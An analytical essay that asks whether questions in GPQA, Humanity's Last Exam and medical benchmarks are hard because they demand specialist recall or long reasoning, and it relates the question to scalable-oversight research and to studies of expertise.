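# Recall and Reasoning as Sources of Difficulty in Graduate-Level Question Sets

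## Two reasons a graduate-level question can be hard

Graduate-level question sets contain test questions that specialists write in their own subjects, at roughly the level of a doctoral student. Other specialists in the subject can answer most of them, but capable outsiders mostly cannot. Developers use the sets to measure AI systems. AI safety researchers also use them to practice for a problem they expect to face later, when people must judge answers from AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. For that purpose, it matters whether outsiders fail because they lack specialist facts or because the reasoning is too long for them. Two invented questions, both much easier than those in real sets, illustrate the difference.

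> A soybean plant grows in a solution that contains every nutrient except nickel. Which nitrogen compound builds up to toxic levels in its leaves?

The answer is urea. Urease, the enzyme that breaks urea down, contains nickel and does not work without it. A physicist who doesn't know this can only guess, however long they think about the question, but could answer it in a few seconds once told.

> A 1 kg block slides from rest down a smooth ramp 5 metres high. At the foot it hits a second 1 kg block and sticks to it. The pair crosses one metre of rough floor (coefficient of friction 0.2), runs up an identical ramp on the far side, and keeps sliding back and forth until it stops. How far from the foot of the first ramp does it come to rest?

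The answer is 25 centimetres, and every law needed to find it is in a school physics textbook. The collision halves the speed, which leaves the pair with enough energy to climb 1.25 metres. Each metre of rough floor uses up 0.2 metres of that height, so the pair covers 6.25 metres of rough floor. Six full crossings bring it back to the first ramp, and it stops 25 centimetres into the seventh. An error at any step carries through to the answer. A solver who assumes that the collision loses no energy, but does everything else correctly, gets 50 centimetres.

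### Why researchers want questions that only experts can answer

People train and check today's AI systems partly by judging what the systems produce. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term "scalable oversight" for supervision that stays reliable after the systems have gained knowledge or abilities that their supervisors lack. The *overseer* is the person or weaker model that has to judge whether a stronger system's answer is right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that humans by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight, so it is hard to verify that any method works on them. Scoring the overseer's judgments requires someone who can tell which answers are right.

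Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, which she called *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then uses the model to try to match the judgement of the more capable group. In work on graduate-level questions, the less capable group, called *non-experts*, are usually skilled people, often with doctorates, answering outside their own field. They represent everyone who will one day face a system more capable than any human specialist. The experts provide an answer key, which will not be available then.

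Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a fuller research plan. The non-experts may question the model however they like, but they can't get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. When the non-experts are satisfied with the results, the experts mark them. Researchers then improve the method and repeat the cycle. They hope to end with a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, without any marking. The plan requires questions that are hard enough for non-experts to need the model, but that experts can answer, so that there is a key to mark against. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that skilled outsiders mostly get wrong even with web search, meets both requirements.

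The plan doesn't specify what the non-experts should lack. One of Cotra's examples has people match the work of expert software engineers on small programming puzzles. She describes these people as not knowing how to code "and/or" being unable to solve the puzzles themselves, which are separate deficits. Some of the help she guesses would be useful makes up for missing knowledge, such as a model that explains technical terms or fetches and summarises papers. Another kind, breaking a problem into pieces for many people, shortens the reasoning each person has to do. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested creating non-experts artificially, by taking people who could do the task and either giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts.

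An experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. They gave people a 52-billion-parameter chat model and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions from high school to professional level. QuALITY tests understanding of a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
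|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

These averages leave out one participant from each task. Working alone, those two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, well above the model's best, so they could not serve as the non-experts, who are supposed to do worse than the model. From other dealings with the pair, the researchers judged that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Two people are thin evidence, and the researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but the scores suggest that experts' advantage over non-experts was knowing more facts on MMLU and having access to the text on QuALITY. Long inference does not seem to have mattered much. This fits the notes of the other participants, who came to trust the model's facts on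 MMLU but to distrust its long chains of reasoning and its arithmetic. The model dates from 2022, and current ones are far better at both. But the participants' distrust means that their gains came largely from borrowing facts, which is weak evidence that people can check an argument they could not have made themselves.

### Handing over the facts

An AI system can be ahead of its overseer because it can read a document the overseer cannot see (an *information gap*), because it has learned specialist facts and concepts the overseer never learned (a *knowledge gap*), or because it can reason from facts they both have to an answer the overseer cannot reach (a *reasoning gap*). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separates out the information gap by including tasks in which a weaker model must judge arguments about an article it cannot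 see. In the remaining tasks nothing is hidden from the judge, and the paper describes the differences between the two sides as "capability and skill/reasoning gaps". That description does not distinguish knowledge from reasoning, so it would put the nickel question and the block question in the same category.

One way to distinguish the two is to give a solver every specialist fact needed for a question it got wrong, then ask the question again. If the solver now answers correctly, the question was *recall-bound* for that solver. If it still fails because the inference is too long or too hard, the question was *reasoning-bound*. A question's appearance doesn't determine which kind it is. A page of biochemical jargon may require only one easy inference, while the block question has no technical vocabulary beyond "coefficient of friction".

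The two terms are not quite symmetric, because a reasoning-bound question can also require knowledge that a non-expert lacks. Some questions need both obscure facts and a long derivation. A non-expert who cannot do the derivation will fail even when given the facts, so the question counts as reasoning-bound.

The test must also limit which facts can be supplied. "Soybeans without nickel build up urea" is true, but supplying it gives away the answer, and if such facts were allowed, every question would count as recall-bound. The facts must therefore be general enough to help with other questions too. This rule is of little use at the recall end of the scale. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) discusses an MMLU question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A reader who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" typically cannot derive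 it from the wording, so the missing fact is the answer itself.

### Equal scores, opposite causes

A toy formula illustrates why an ordinary test score can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of question. Nobody has fitted the formula to data.

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × r^k × s^n

A question requires k facts and n reasoning steps. The solver has each fact with probability r and gets each step right with probability s. A solver who has all the facts and gets every step right answers correctly. Any other solver guesses and is correct with probability g, which is 0.25 when there are four options.

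Suppose a question requires three facts and two easy steps (s = 0.95), and the solver has only a 0.3 chance of recalling each fact. The chance of recalling all three is 0.3³ = 0.027, and the chance of completing both steps is about 0.90. Including correct guesses, accuracy is about 27%, barely better than guessing alone. Now suppose the solver is almost certain to recall each of the three facts (r = 0.95) but must complete twenty steps, with a 0.85 chance of success at each. Most of those steps will go well, but the chance that all twenty do is under 4%, so accuracy is again about 27%.

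| | As first asked | Solver has every fact | Solver gets every step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts, two steps | 27% | 93% | 27% |
| Common facts, twenty steps | 27% | 28% | 89% |

Supplying the facts nearly solves the question that depends on rare facts but barely helps with the one that takes twenty steps. The reverse is true of perfect reasoning. A researcher who saw only the left-hand column would have no reason to treat the two questions differently. The researcher also couldn't distinguish 28% from 27% in practice, because chance alone moves the score on a test of 100 such questions by about four points.

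Most real questions probably lie between these extremes. With three facts at 0.6 and ten steps at 0.9, for example, accuracy is about 31%. Supplying the facts raises it to 51%, and perfect reasoning without the facts raises it to 41%. Doing both raises it to 100%, far more than the two separate gains combined. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities for facts and steps, each kind of help raises accuracy more for a solver who already has the other. The same facts will therefore help a strong reasoner more than a weak one, so the benefit of supplying them depends on the solver as well as the question.

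The formula relies on several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that facts are independent, but a chemist who lacks one fact about virus assembly probably lacks others too. It also treats steps as independent and errors as final, although real solvers notice absurd results and go back. It assumes that everyone who fails to work out the answer guesses correctly at the same rate, but partial knowledge can rule out an option, and a well-made wrong answer can attract people who know a little. The assumption that most needs watching is that the solver knows from the start which facts to use and in what order.

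### What the solver already remembers

The numbers k and n depend on who is answering the question. Someone who has taught mechanics for years may remember that when a block sticks to another of equal mass, the pair can climb only a quarter as high. That person replaces a short derivation with a single remembered result, so in the formula n goes down and k goes up. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about school maths problems. A solver who has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, while one who has seen ten thousand may solve the next by following a familiar pattern. For the practised solver, the problem may no longer test reasoning.

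The handover test also has this difficulty, because somebody has to choose the list of facts. An expert's list might include the quarter-height result, while a textbook's would stop at the conservation laws, so the novice would have to work the result out. The same question could then be recall-bound for the novice with the expert's list and reasoning-bound with the textbook's.

Psychologists have studied this trade-off between memory and reasoning since long before language models existed. Skill at chess seems to depend on memory as well as reasoning, even though both players see the whole board and a beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, start from Adriaan de Groot's earlier findings that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but are much better at coming up with the right ones. They tested a master,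 a class A player (a rank below master) and a beginner. Each saw a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory. Of the 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

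So the master's advantage came from a store of familiar groupings rather than a better general memory. Over three quarters of the groups he recalled were of three common types, such as chains of pawns and castled kings. He was not relying on memories of particular games either, since he recognised four of the nine positions in a later set but scored about the same on those as on the rest (83% against 79%). Chase and Simon concluded that years of practice had turned slow, conscious deduction into fast perception. They tested only three players, but their theory has held up fairly well. *Expert Memory*, a later comparison of four theories of chess players' memory, found it consistent with most of the data, although a successor called template theory did better.

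Some of what looks like a reasoning gap under the handover test may be a gap in knowledge that can't be handed over in writing. For example, a hard chess position is reasoning-bound for a beginner by this test, because the beginner has the rules and the board and still can't find the move. But much of what a master has and the beginner lacks is knowledge built up over years, which no one can simply write down for the beginner.

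### Knowing which fact matters

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles. The undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as springs or blocks on slopes, while the doctoral students grouped them by the physical law that applied, even when the problems looked different. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds a problem compared with 30. In a second set, designed so that problems with the same objects could fall under different laws and vice versa, one novice labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy,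 although both were momentum problems.

The size of the contrast is open to doubt, since the 1981 study tested only eight undergraduates, who may not represent novices in general. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar sorting task, using some of the original problems, to three whole classes and reported findings that differed from those of 1981.

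The later parts of the 1981 work are more useful here, though they involved even fewer people. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems with an inclined plane. The novices discussed angles, masses and friction, and one mentioned conservation of energy, but they didn't say when to use it. The experts included such conditions, such as using conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth. In another task, two novices with A grades in mechanics had to name a basic approach to each of 20 problems. They either spoke in generalities or went straight to equations. The experts named a law, which they chose by features not stated outright in the text, such as a clear "before and after" with no outside forces. Yet when larger groups circled the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was, experts and novices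 chose much the same words.

Suppose a student sees ramps and heights in the block question, applies conservation of energy from start to finish, and answers 50 centimetres. It is hard to call this a failure of recall, because the student knows that momentum is conserved in collisions and could have recited it on request. It is nearly as hard to call it a failure of reasoning, since each line of the working follows properly from a bad choice at the start. The missing piece could be written as a fact ("when two bodies stick together, use momentum"), but the solver would still have to recognise that it applies to this problem. That recognition is partly inference and partly the trained perception that Chase and Simon found in their chess master. The toy formula has no term for it, because the formula assumes the route to the solution is already known.

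The handover test has the same problem. Giving a solver exactly the laws a question requires also reveals which laws are relevant. A student who is given "momentum is conserved when bodies collide" already knows this, but will probably use it because it was provided. The test will then classify the question as recall-bound even though the student wasn't missing any facts. An experimenter can partly guard against this by mixing the necessary facts with true but irrelevant ones, so that the solver still has to choose.

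## What the making of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam shows

How researchers choose questions affects what makes those questions hard. GPQA tested its questions on people inside and outside each question's field. Humanity's Last Exam, a larger set released in 2025, tested its questions on AI models and kept the ones the models got wrong.

### GPQA's questions and human results

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in 2023. "Google-proof" means that a search engine should not be enough to find the answer. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Other specialists in the same subject then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields. Rein and colleagues ask readers not to post the questions online, because AI developers could end up training models on them.

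The main GPQA set contains 448 questions. Rein and colleagues reported that experts answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Non-experts could search the web and spent over 30 minutes on a typical question, but answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

Many papers on AI models use only 198 of these questions, the Diamond subset. The makers kept a question for Diamond if the experts agreed on the answer and most of the non-experts got it wrong. By the usual count, 93 of the 198 are in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, lists Diamond as the smallest of three nested sets, inside the 448 questions and a wider collection of 546. It also gives 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, which is probably a mistake. Experts had to succeed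 on a question for it to enter Diamond, so their score should be well above 65%, and the non-experts' score should be below 34%. Some of that wider gap would come from the selection itself, because picking questions that non-experts happened to miss lowers their score even if those questions are no harder than the rest.

Researchers who use the set disagree about what it tests. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, list Diamond under "knowledge-intensive reasoning", and *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) lists it under almost the same heading. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, describe it as a test of graduate-level scientific reasoning, while *USA* mentions both specialist expertise and multi-step reasoning. These are passing descriptions in lists of test sets, so they are weak evidence of what it tests.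 *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* also puts MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining two to four pieces of evidence, under the same heading as GPQA, while Shen and Yao put MuSiQue in a separate category for multi-step questions.

### The argument from equally trained non-experts

The human results suggest a simple argument that GPQA is mostly recall-bound. The experts and non-experts were all trained scientists used to long, careful thought. There is no reason to think that chemists are better at general reasoning than physicists, and a chemist who is the expert on a chemistry question becomes the non-expert on a physics question. Differences in general reasoning ability should therefore roughly cancel out. The main remaining difference is that the experts have studied the field, so knowledge of the field must explain why they score 65% and the non-experts 34%. On this view, developers who present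 GPQA scores as a measure of reasoning have mislabelled a test of specialist knowledge.

The toy formula can test how strong the argument's assumptions are. After a correction for lucky guesses, experts could solve about 53% of the questions and non-experts about 12%, a ratio of roughly 4.4. If both groups are equally reliable at each reasoning step, the steps cancel and recall of facts must account for the whole ratio. With three facts per question, the ratio would be about 4.4 if experts had a 0.9 chance of recalling each fact and non-experts had a 0.55 chance.

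But the same ratio can come from reasoning alone. If both groups know the same facts and each question takes ten steps, experts who get each step right 95% of the time would outscore non-experts who get each step right 82% of the time by about the same ratio. A gap of thirteen points per step seems plausible for people working in an unfamiliar subject. The argument therefore depends on the claim that people with equal general ability reason equally reliably in a field that only one of them has studied.

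That claim is doubtful, because training in a field teaches methods of inference along with facts. Organic chemists learn to follow electrons through a reaction step by step. Physicists learn which terms they can safely drop from an equation, and geneticists learn to infer the parents' genes from the offspring of a cross. An outsider can read a description of any of these methods in a few minutes but needs practice to use it reliably. The undergraduates in Chi and colleagues' sorting experiments had a similar problem with the laws of mechanics. A question that depends on a method from another field can therefore be reasoning-bound even for a physicist who reasons well about physics.

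Some of the experts' errors also count against a pure recall account. The nine points between 65% and 74% are mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards, so they probably had the necessary knowledge and misapplied it. The remaining 26% is harder to interpret, because some of those questions may have faulty answers. Others may come from a part of the subject that the expert had never studied, since a specialist in one branch of chemistry knows less about the others. Errors on unfamiliar topics fit the recall account well.

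### Why a search can fail

The non-experts' web access can be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. In principle, they could look up any published fact in their half hour with a search engine, so a score of only 34% would mean they failed at the reasoning. The same score can therefore be evidence of missing knowledge, because the non-experts were good at reasoning, or of poor reasoning, because they could look up the facts.

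The second argument is no safer than the first, because a search can fail for at least three reasons:

- **The searcher never finds the fact.** It may be in a paper that few people have read, or the searcher may not know what to type. A physicist looking at a drawing of a chemical reaction may not realise that the reaction has a name, and there is little to search for without one. The question may then be recall-bound.
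- **The searcher finds the fact but doesn't understand it.** Specialist pages explain terms using other specialist terms, and an outsider might need weeks of study before the key sentence is of any use.
- **The searcher understands every fact but can't put them together.** The question is then reasoning-bound.

Failing to understand a page is the hardest of these to classify. Like the beginner at chess, a person who can't understand the page would fail the handover test because they lack knowledge that takes time to build up. A semester of teaching might give them that knowledge, though a page of notes could not.

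Web access does exclude questions that depend on one easily found fact, such as the nickel question, which a non-expert with a search engine would get right within minutes. These are the clearest examples of recall-bound questions, and GPQA should contain fewer of them than an ordinary exam in the same subjects. Non-experts could still score 34% either on a set of questions about facts buried in obscure papers or on a set that requires long derivations from textbook principles. The human results make it likely that non-experts fail because they lack training in the field, but they don't show how much of that training consists of facts, concepts or skill at inference.

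### Humanity's Last Exam and its published examples

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older sets such as MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, from higher mathematics to classical ballet. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short answer. Around 14% include an image.

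Humanity's Last Exam presents six example questions, which appear to be hard for different reasons. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles supports. General knowledge of anatomy is unlikely to yield the number, so the fact that a solver lacks is more or less the answer itself. Another shows an inscription from a Roman tombstone in Palmyrene, the script of the ancient Syrian city of Palmyra, and asks for a translation. The inscription is only a few words long and the question supplies the letters in the Latin alphabet, so anyone with a suitable word list could probably translate it. For almost everyone, the difficulty of both questions seems to lie in recall.

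The computer science example, by contrast, describes a random process that moves a pair of neighbouring points around a network, one point at a time. The solver must say which kinds of network make every possible position equally likely in the long run. The question defines its special terms, and most of the remaining work is applying standard theory about random processes. Someone who knows that theory still has to work out the argument.

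The chemistry example could test either recall or reasoning. It shows a three-stage reaction and asks what type of step occurs at each stage. A chemist could work out the answer by counting electrons, or could remember it, because the reaction is well known in organic chemistry. The six examples were chosen to display the set's diversity, so they can't show how common each kind of question is.

### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

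*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, gives the selection rules in full. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried to answer each submitted question. A question with an exact answer went forward to human reviewers only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model succeeded, since that model might have guessed. Question writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers.

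This filter doesn't distinguish obscure questions from deep ones. Under the toy formula, a model will usually fail a question that requires a single fact it has a 2% chance of recalling. A question that requires only reasoning would need about 24 steps to be equally hard if the model gets each step right 85% of the time, and about 76 steps if it gets 95% right. A specialist may know hundreds of suitable facts from their own research, but a 76-step problem with a short, checkable answer is hard to invent. As models get better at reasoning, question writers have to make reasoning problems longer, but better reasoning doesn't help a model with an isolated fact that was missing from its training data.

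The formula probably exaggerates the advantage of obscure facts. A good mathematician can write a short problem that depends on one unusual idea, and a model may fail to find that idea even if it is reliable at routine steps. Still, an author needs rarer facts to stump a model than to stump a person. A textbook fact from another field is enough to stump a non-expert without a search engine, but AI models have usually learned from the textbooks.

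Several rules for authors and reviewers also leave room for obscure questions. The submission rules accept questions that require either graduate-level expertise or knowledge of "highly specific topics", such as trivia and local customs. Instructions to reviewers allow "a handful" of film and television trivia questions. The organisers also wanted some questions based on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge not readily available online. Outsiders often cannot deduce the result of an experiment they have never read about. In the second round of review, the organisers asked reviewers to give low scores to questions that were hard only because they required large calculations or running code. This removes some long problems, though probably not very interesting ones.

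Other rules favour depth. Reviewers were supposed to look for questions that take a high level of human intelligence to work out. The organisers used models with search tools to identify questions that might be easy to look up, then checked these by hand and removed any that were. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a question can stump models without testing advanced knowledge, so they introduced two rounds of human review. But they estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five. A reviewer can see in that time that a question is specialised, but it is harder to judge whether it requires a long derivation or just one rare fact, especially outside the reviewer's own narrow area.

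The rewards could have encouraged either kind of question. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 questions they considered best and $500 for each of the next 500, which gave contributors a reason to aim for quality. But anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, so a contributor who mainly wanted co-authorship could submit whatever acceptable question took the least effort to write.

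Every model may also fail a question because its official answer is wrong. Keeping only the questions that models fail can therefore greatly raise the error rate. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers, models would have "failed" nearly all of these, and about 2,100 would have passed the filter, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions that did. These figures are only illustrative, since authors could try several versions of one question and reviewers later removed some of the errors.

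FutureHouse, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues checked further and estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and on 15.4% of the public set as a whole. The 18% figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question that even one reviewer disputed, but they point out that a lone reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that supports the answer. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from obscure facts rather than errors. Wrong answers, however, would make a set look harder without requiring any more knowledge or reasoning.

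### The charge that it tests trivia

The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* paraphrases an objection that Niels Rogge, an AI specialist, made soon after the exam's release. He argued that memorising obscure facts is less valuable than developing practical abilities. The article gives no estimate from him of how many questions test obscure facts.

*A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, an essay from the EvalEval project on AI evaluation, raises the possibility that the prizes encouraged difficulty for its own sake and that contributors wrote questions that were "overly obscure, convoluted" or similar to trick questions. It doesn't identify any such questions. The two it reproduces, a chess problem and a geometry problem about fitting a sphere into a package, both depend mainly on reasoning. The essay also praises the makers for avoiding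 searchable questions to probe deeper reasoning.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter open the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) with the hummingbird and Palmyrene questions and one about syllables in Biblical Hebrew. They argue that a high score shows only that a system is good at the test, and that developers have improved their scores by preparing for it. When they wrote, the best score had risen to 38.3%, from 8% for o1 around the time of release. Their argument would apply equally to a set made up entirely of mathematical proofs, so it doesn't depend on the questions being trivia.

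Defenders of the set can point to its large share of mathematics, which the *Nature* paper puts at 41%, or roughly 1,025 questions. The Decoder reported 42% for an early edition of 3,000 questions. The makers say they emphasise "world-class mathematics problems aimed at testing deep reasoning skills". The EvalEval essay asks whether the share is so high because of who contributed, how the prizes worked or which answers are easiest to check by computer. Even if these factors do explain the share, the questions are still mathematics, so the explanation doesn't support the charge of trivia.

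The subject mix of Humanity's Last Exam makes it hard to argue that most of its questions are recall-bound. Biology and medicine, the humanities and social sciences, and the "other" category together make up 29% of the questions, and chemistry brings the total to 36%. Even if all of these were recall-bound, many questions in mathematics, physics, computing or engineering would also have to be recall-bound to make a majority.

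A question's subject label doesn't determine what the question requires. The published mathematics example asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two objects in higher category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. It defines that term but relies on several others that mathematicians in other branches may never have met, so they would need a lot of explanation before they could reason about the answer.

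Model scores by subject provide a rough check. Phan and colleagues report results on text-only questions for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models built to reason at length, which the organisers had not used in the filter. The shares in the table are for the full set.

| Subject | Share of questions | o3-mini, high setting | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
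| Computer science and AI | 10% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Physics | 9% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Other | 9% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Engineering | 4% | 6.5% | 14.5% |

The scores by subject give only weak support to the idea that the mathematics questions depend on reasoning. If mathematics questions mostly require reasoning and humanities questions mostly require facts, a model that reasons well but knows relatively little should do much better at mathematics. The results for o3-mini, the smaller model in OpenAI's o3 series, fit this pattern. It scored more than three times as high in mathematics as in the humanities and social sciences, and it also did well in physics. DeepSeek-R1, however, did slightly better in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics. It is a very large model and may know more obscure facts,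 but that wouldn't explain why its mathematics score was only half of o3-mini's. There are also at most about 225 questions in the humanities and social sciences, so a few lucky answers would noticeably change a model's score.

The criticism that the questions are trivia is fair for some of them but probably not for most. The makers' stated aims don't establish the proportion, because their rules allowed both deep problems and trivia. The model filter doesn't show why people outside a field would fail, because it involved no group of non-experts like the one that tried GPQA. The EvalEval essay suggests that researchers could investigate more directly by reading the written solutions that every question writer had to submit and recording whether each question calls for recall, deduction or some other skill.

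## Sorting questions by the facts and steps they need

Researchers can also label each question by whether it mainly requires facts or reasoning, either by reading it themselves or by training a classifier to imitate human readers' judgments. They can then count the questions of each type in a set, though the accuracy of the counts depends on the accuracy of the labels.

### A classifier for medical questions

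*Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12,609 questions from 11 medical and biological sets into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy" groups. One knowledge-heavy question asks which element causes blind staggers, a form of poisoning in livestock. In one reasoning-heavy question, the solver must choose a treatment for a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a tractor and who is sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils.

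The team started from MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 difficult exam questions already labelled as reasoning (1,861) or knowledge (589). They trained PubMedBERT, a language model built for biomedical text, to predict these labels, and held out 100 questions, 50 with each label, for a final test. Two medically trained annotators also labelled these 100 questions. Under their guidelines, a question was reasoning-heavy if it required several steps of clinical reasoning, a synthesis of several findings or a diagnostic judgement, and knowledge-heavy if recalling a single fact or concept was enough. The annotators used their own judgement in unclear cases.

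The annotators' labels matched the original labels on 79% of the test questions, and the classifier's matched on 81%. The classifier's labels matched the annotators' on 81%. On 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, the classifier's labels matched those of medical experts on 85%.

Across all 11 sets, the classifier labelled 32.8% of questions reasoning-heavy. The figures for each set in the table below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025). The table's last two columns show the accuracy of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on each type of question.

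| Question set | Questions | Reasoning-heavy | o4-mini on knowledge | o4-mini on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% | 41.7% | 45.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 1,535 | 11.7% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 65.4% | 94.8% | 92.1% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% | 80.2% | 90.5% |
| NEJM | 603 | 45.4% | 83.0% | 88.7% |
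| Lancet | 412 | 31.8% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| GPQA, medical part | 390 | 3.8% | 80.3% | 60.0% |
| MedBullets, four options | 308 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 87.4% |
| MedBullets, five options | 308 | 97.7% | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biomedical part | 147 | 21.8% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| All | 12,609 | 32.8% | 77.0% | 68.9% |

The overall share of reasoning-heavy questions depends heavily on which sets the team included. MedMCQA alone supplies a third of the questions, and very few of them are reasoning-heavy. If each set counted equally, the share would be about 41%.

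Every model in the main comparisons did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for medical reasoning, answered 56.9% of knowledge-heavy questions correctly and 44.8% of reasoning-heavy ones. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% and 64.3%. Thapa and colleagues conclude that current medical tests largely measure factual recall and that models are weaker at reasoning.

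### How far people agree on the labels

Each label applied to half of the test questions, so random labelling would match half of them. The annotators' 79% agreement was therefore a little under 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only 100 questions, each of the percentages could also be off by about eight points in either direction.

The original labels are doubtful. The 2025 version of the paper describes them as expert annotations, but *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains that they came from GPT-4o. The model received each question with its answer and an expert's explanation, and judged whether the question mainly tested reasoning or understanding of medical knowledge. Experts then checked a tenth of the labels and rejected about 4.3%.

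That rate is much lower than the 21% of labels that Thapa and colleagues' annotators disputed. Part of the difference may come from the test sample, in which knowledge labels were twice as common as in the full set. The two groups also had different tasks. Zuo and colleagues' experts were checking existing labels, and people often accept a label that seems reasonable even if they would have chosen the other one. The 21% is probably a better guide to how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

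Labels also depend on the instructions. Zuo and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider the number and complexity of reasoning steps and the amount of information in the question. The last criterion favours long questions, so it isn't surprising that Thapa and colleagues predicted 72% of the labels from word count alone. The prompt in *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical question set, gives less guidance. It defines reasoning questions as "complicated, reasoning-heavy questions" and includes no answer or explanation.

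Some of the classifier's errors fit this bias towards length. One question gives a long list of test results for a woman with signs of diabetes, but the solver only has to name the right screening test for kidney disease. An expert labelled it knowledge-heavy, while the classifier labelled it reasoning-heavy. The classifier also labelled a two-line question about a boy with bleeding joints and affected uncles on both sides of his family as knowledge-heavy, when the expert had labelled it reasoning-heavy. Sometimes the expert's label seems wrong. One question asks which cancer was most common in a particular study of French nuclear workers, and the expert labelled it as reasoning, although it is hard to see how anyone could deduce the answer.

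These errors make the 32.8% figure uncertain. If the experts were right about all 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, half of which the classifier had called reasoning-heavy, then the classifier made 15 errors. If those errors were split evenly between the two types, the true share of reasoning-heavy questions across the sets would be about 38%. The share would be about 23% if all 15 were among the questions called reasoning-heavy, and about 53% if all were among those called recall. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these sets contain a lot of recall, but only weakly supports the claim that two thirds of their questions are recall.

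### Difficulty mixed up with type

The gap in accuracy between the two types is even less reliable, because MedXpertQA, a very hard set, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. It excludes questions that people or AI models found easy, and each question has ten options, so blind guessing scores 10% rather than the usual 20% or 25%.

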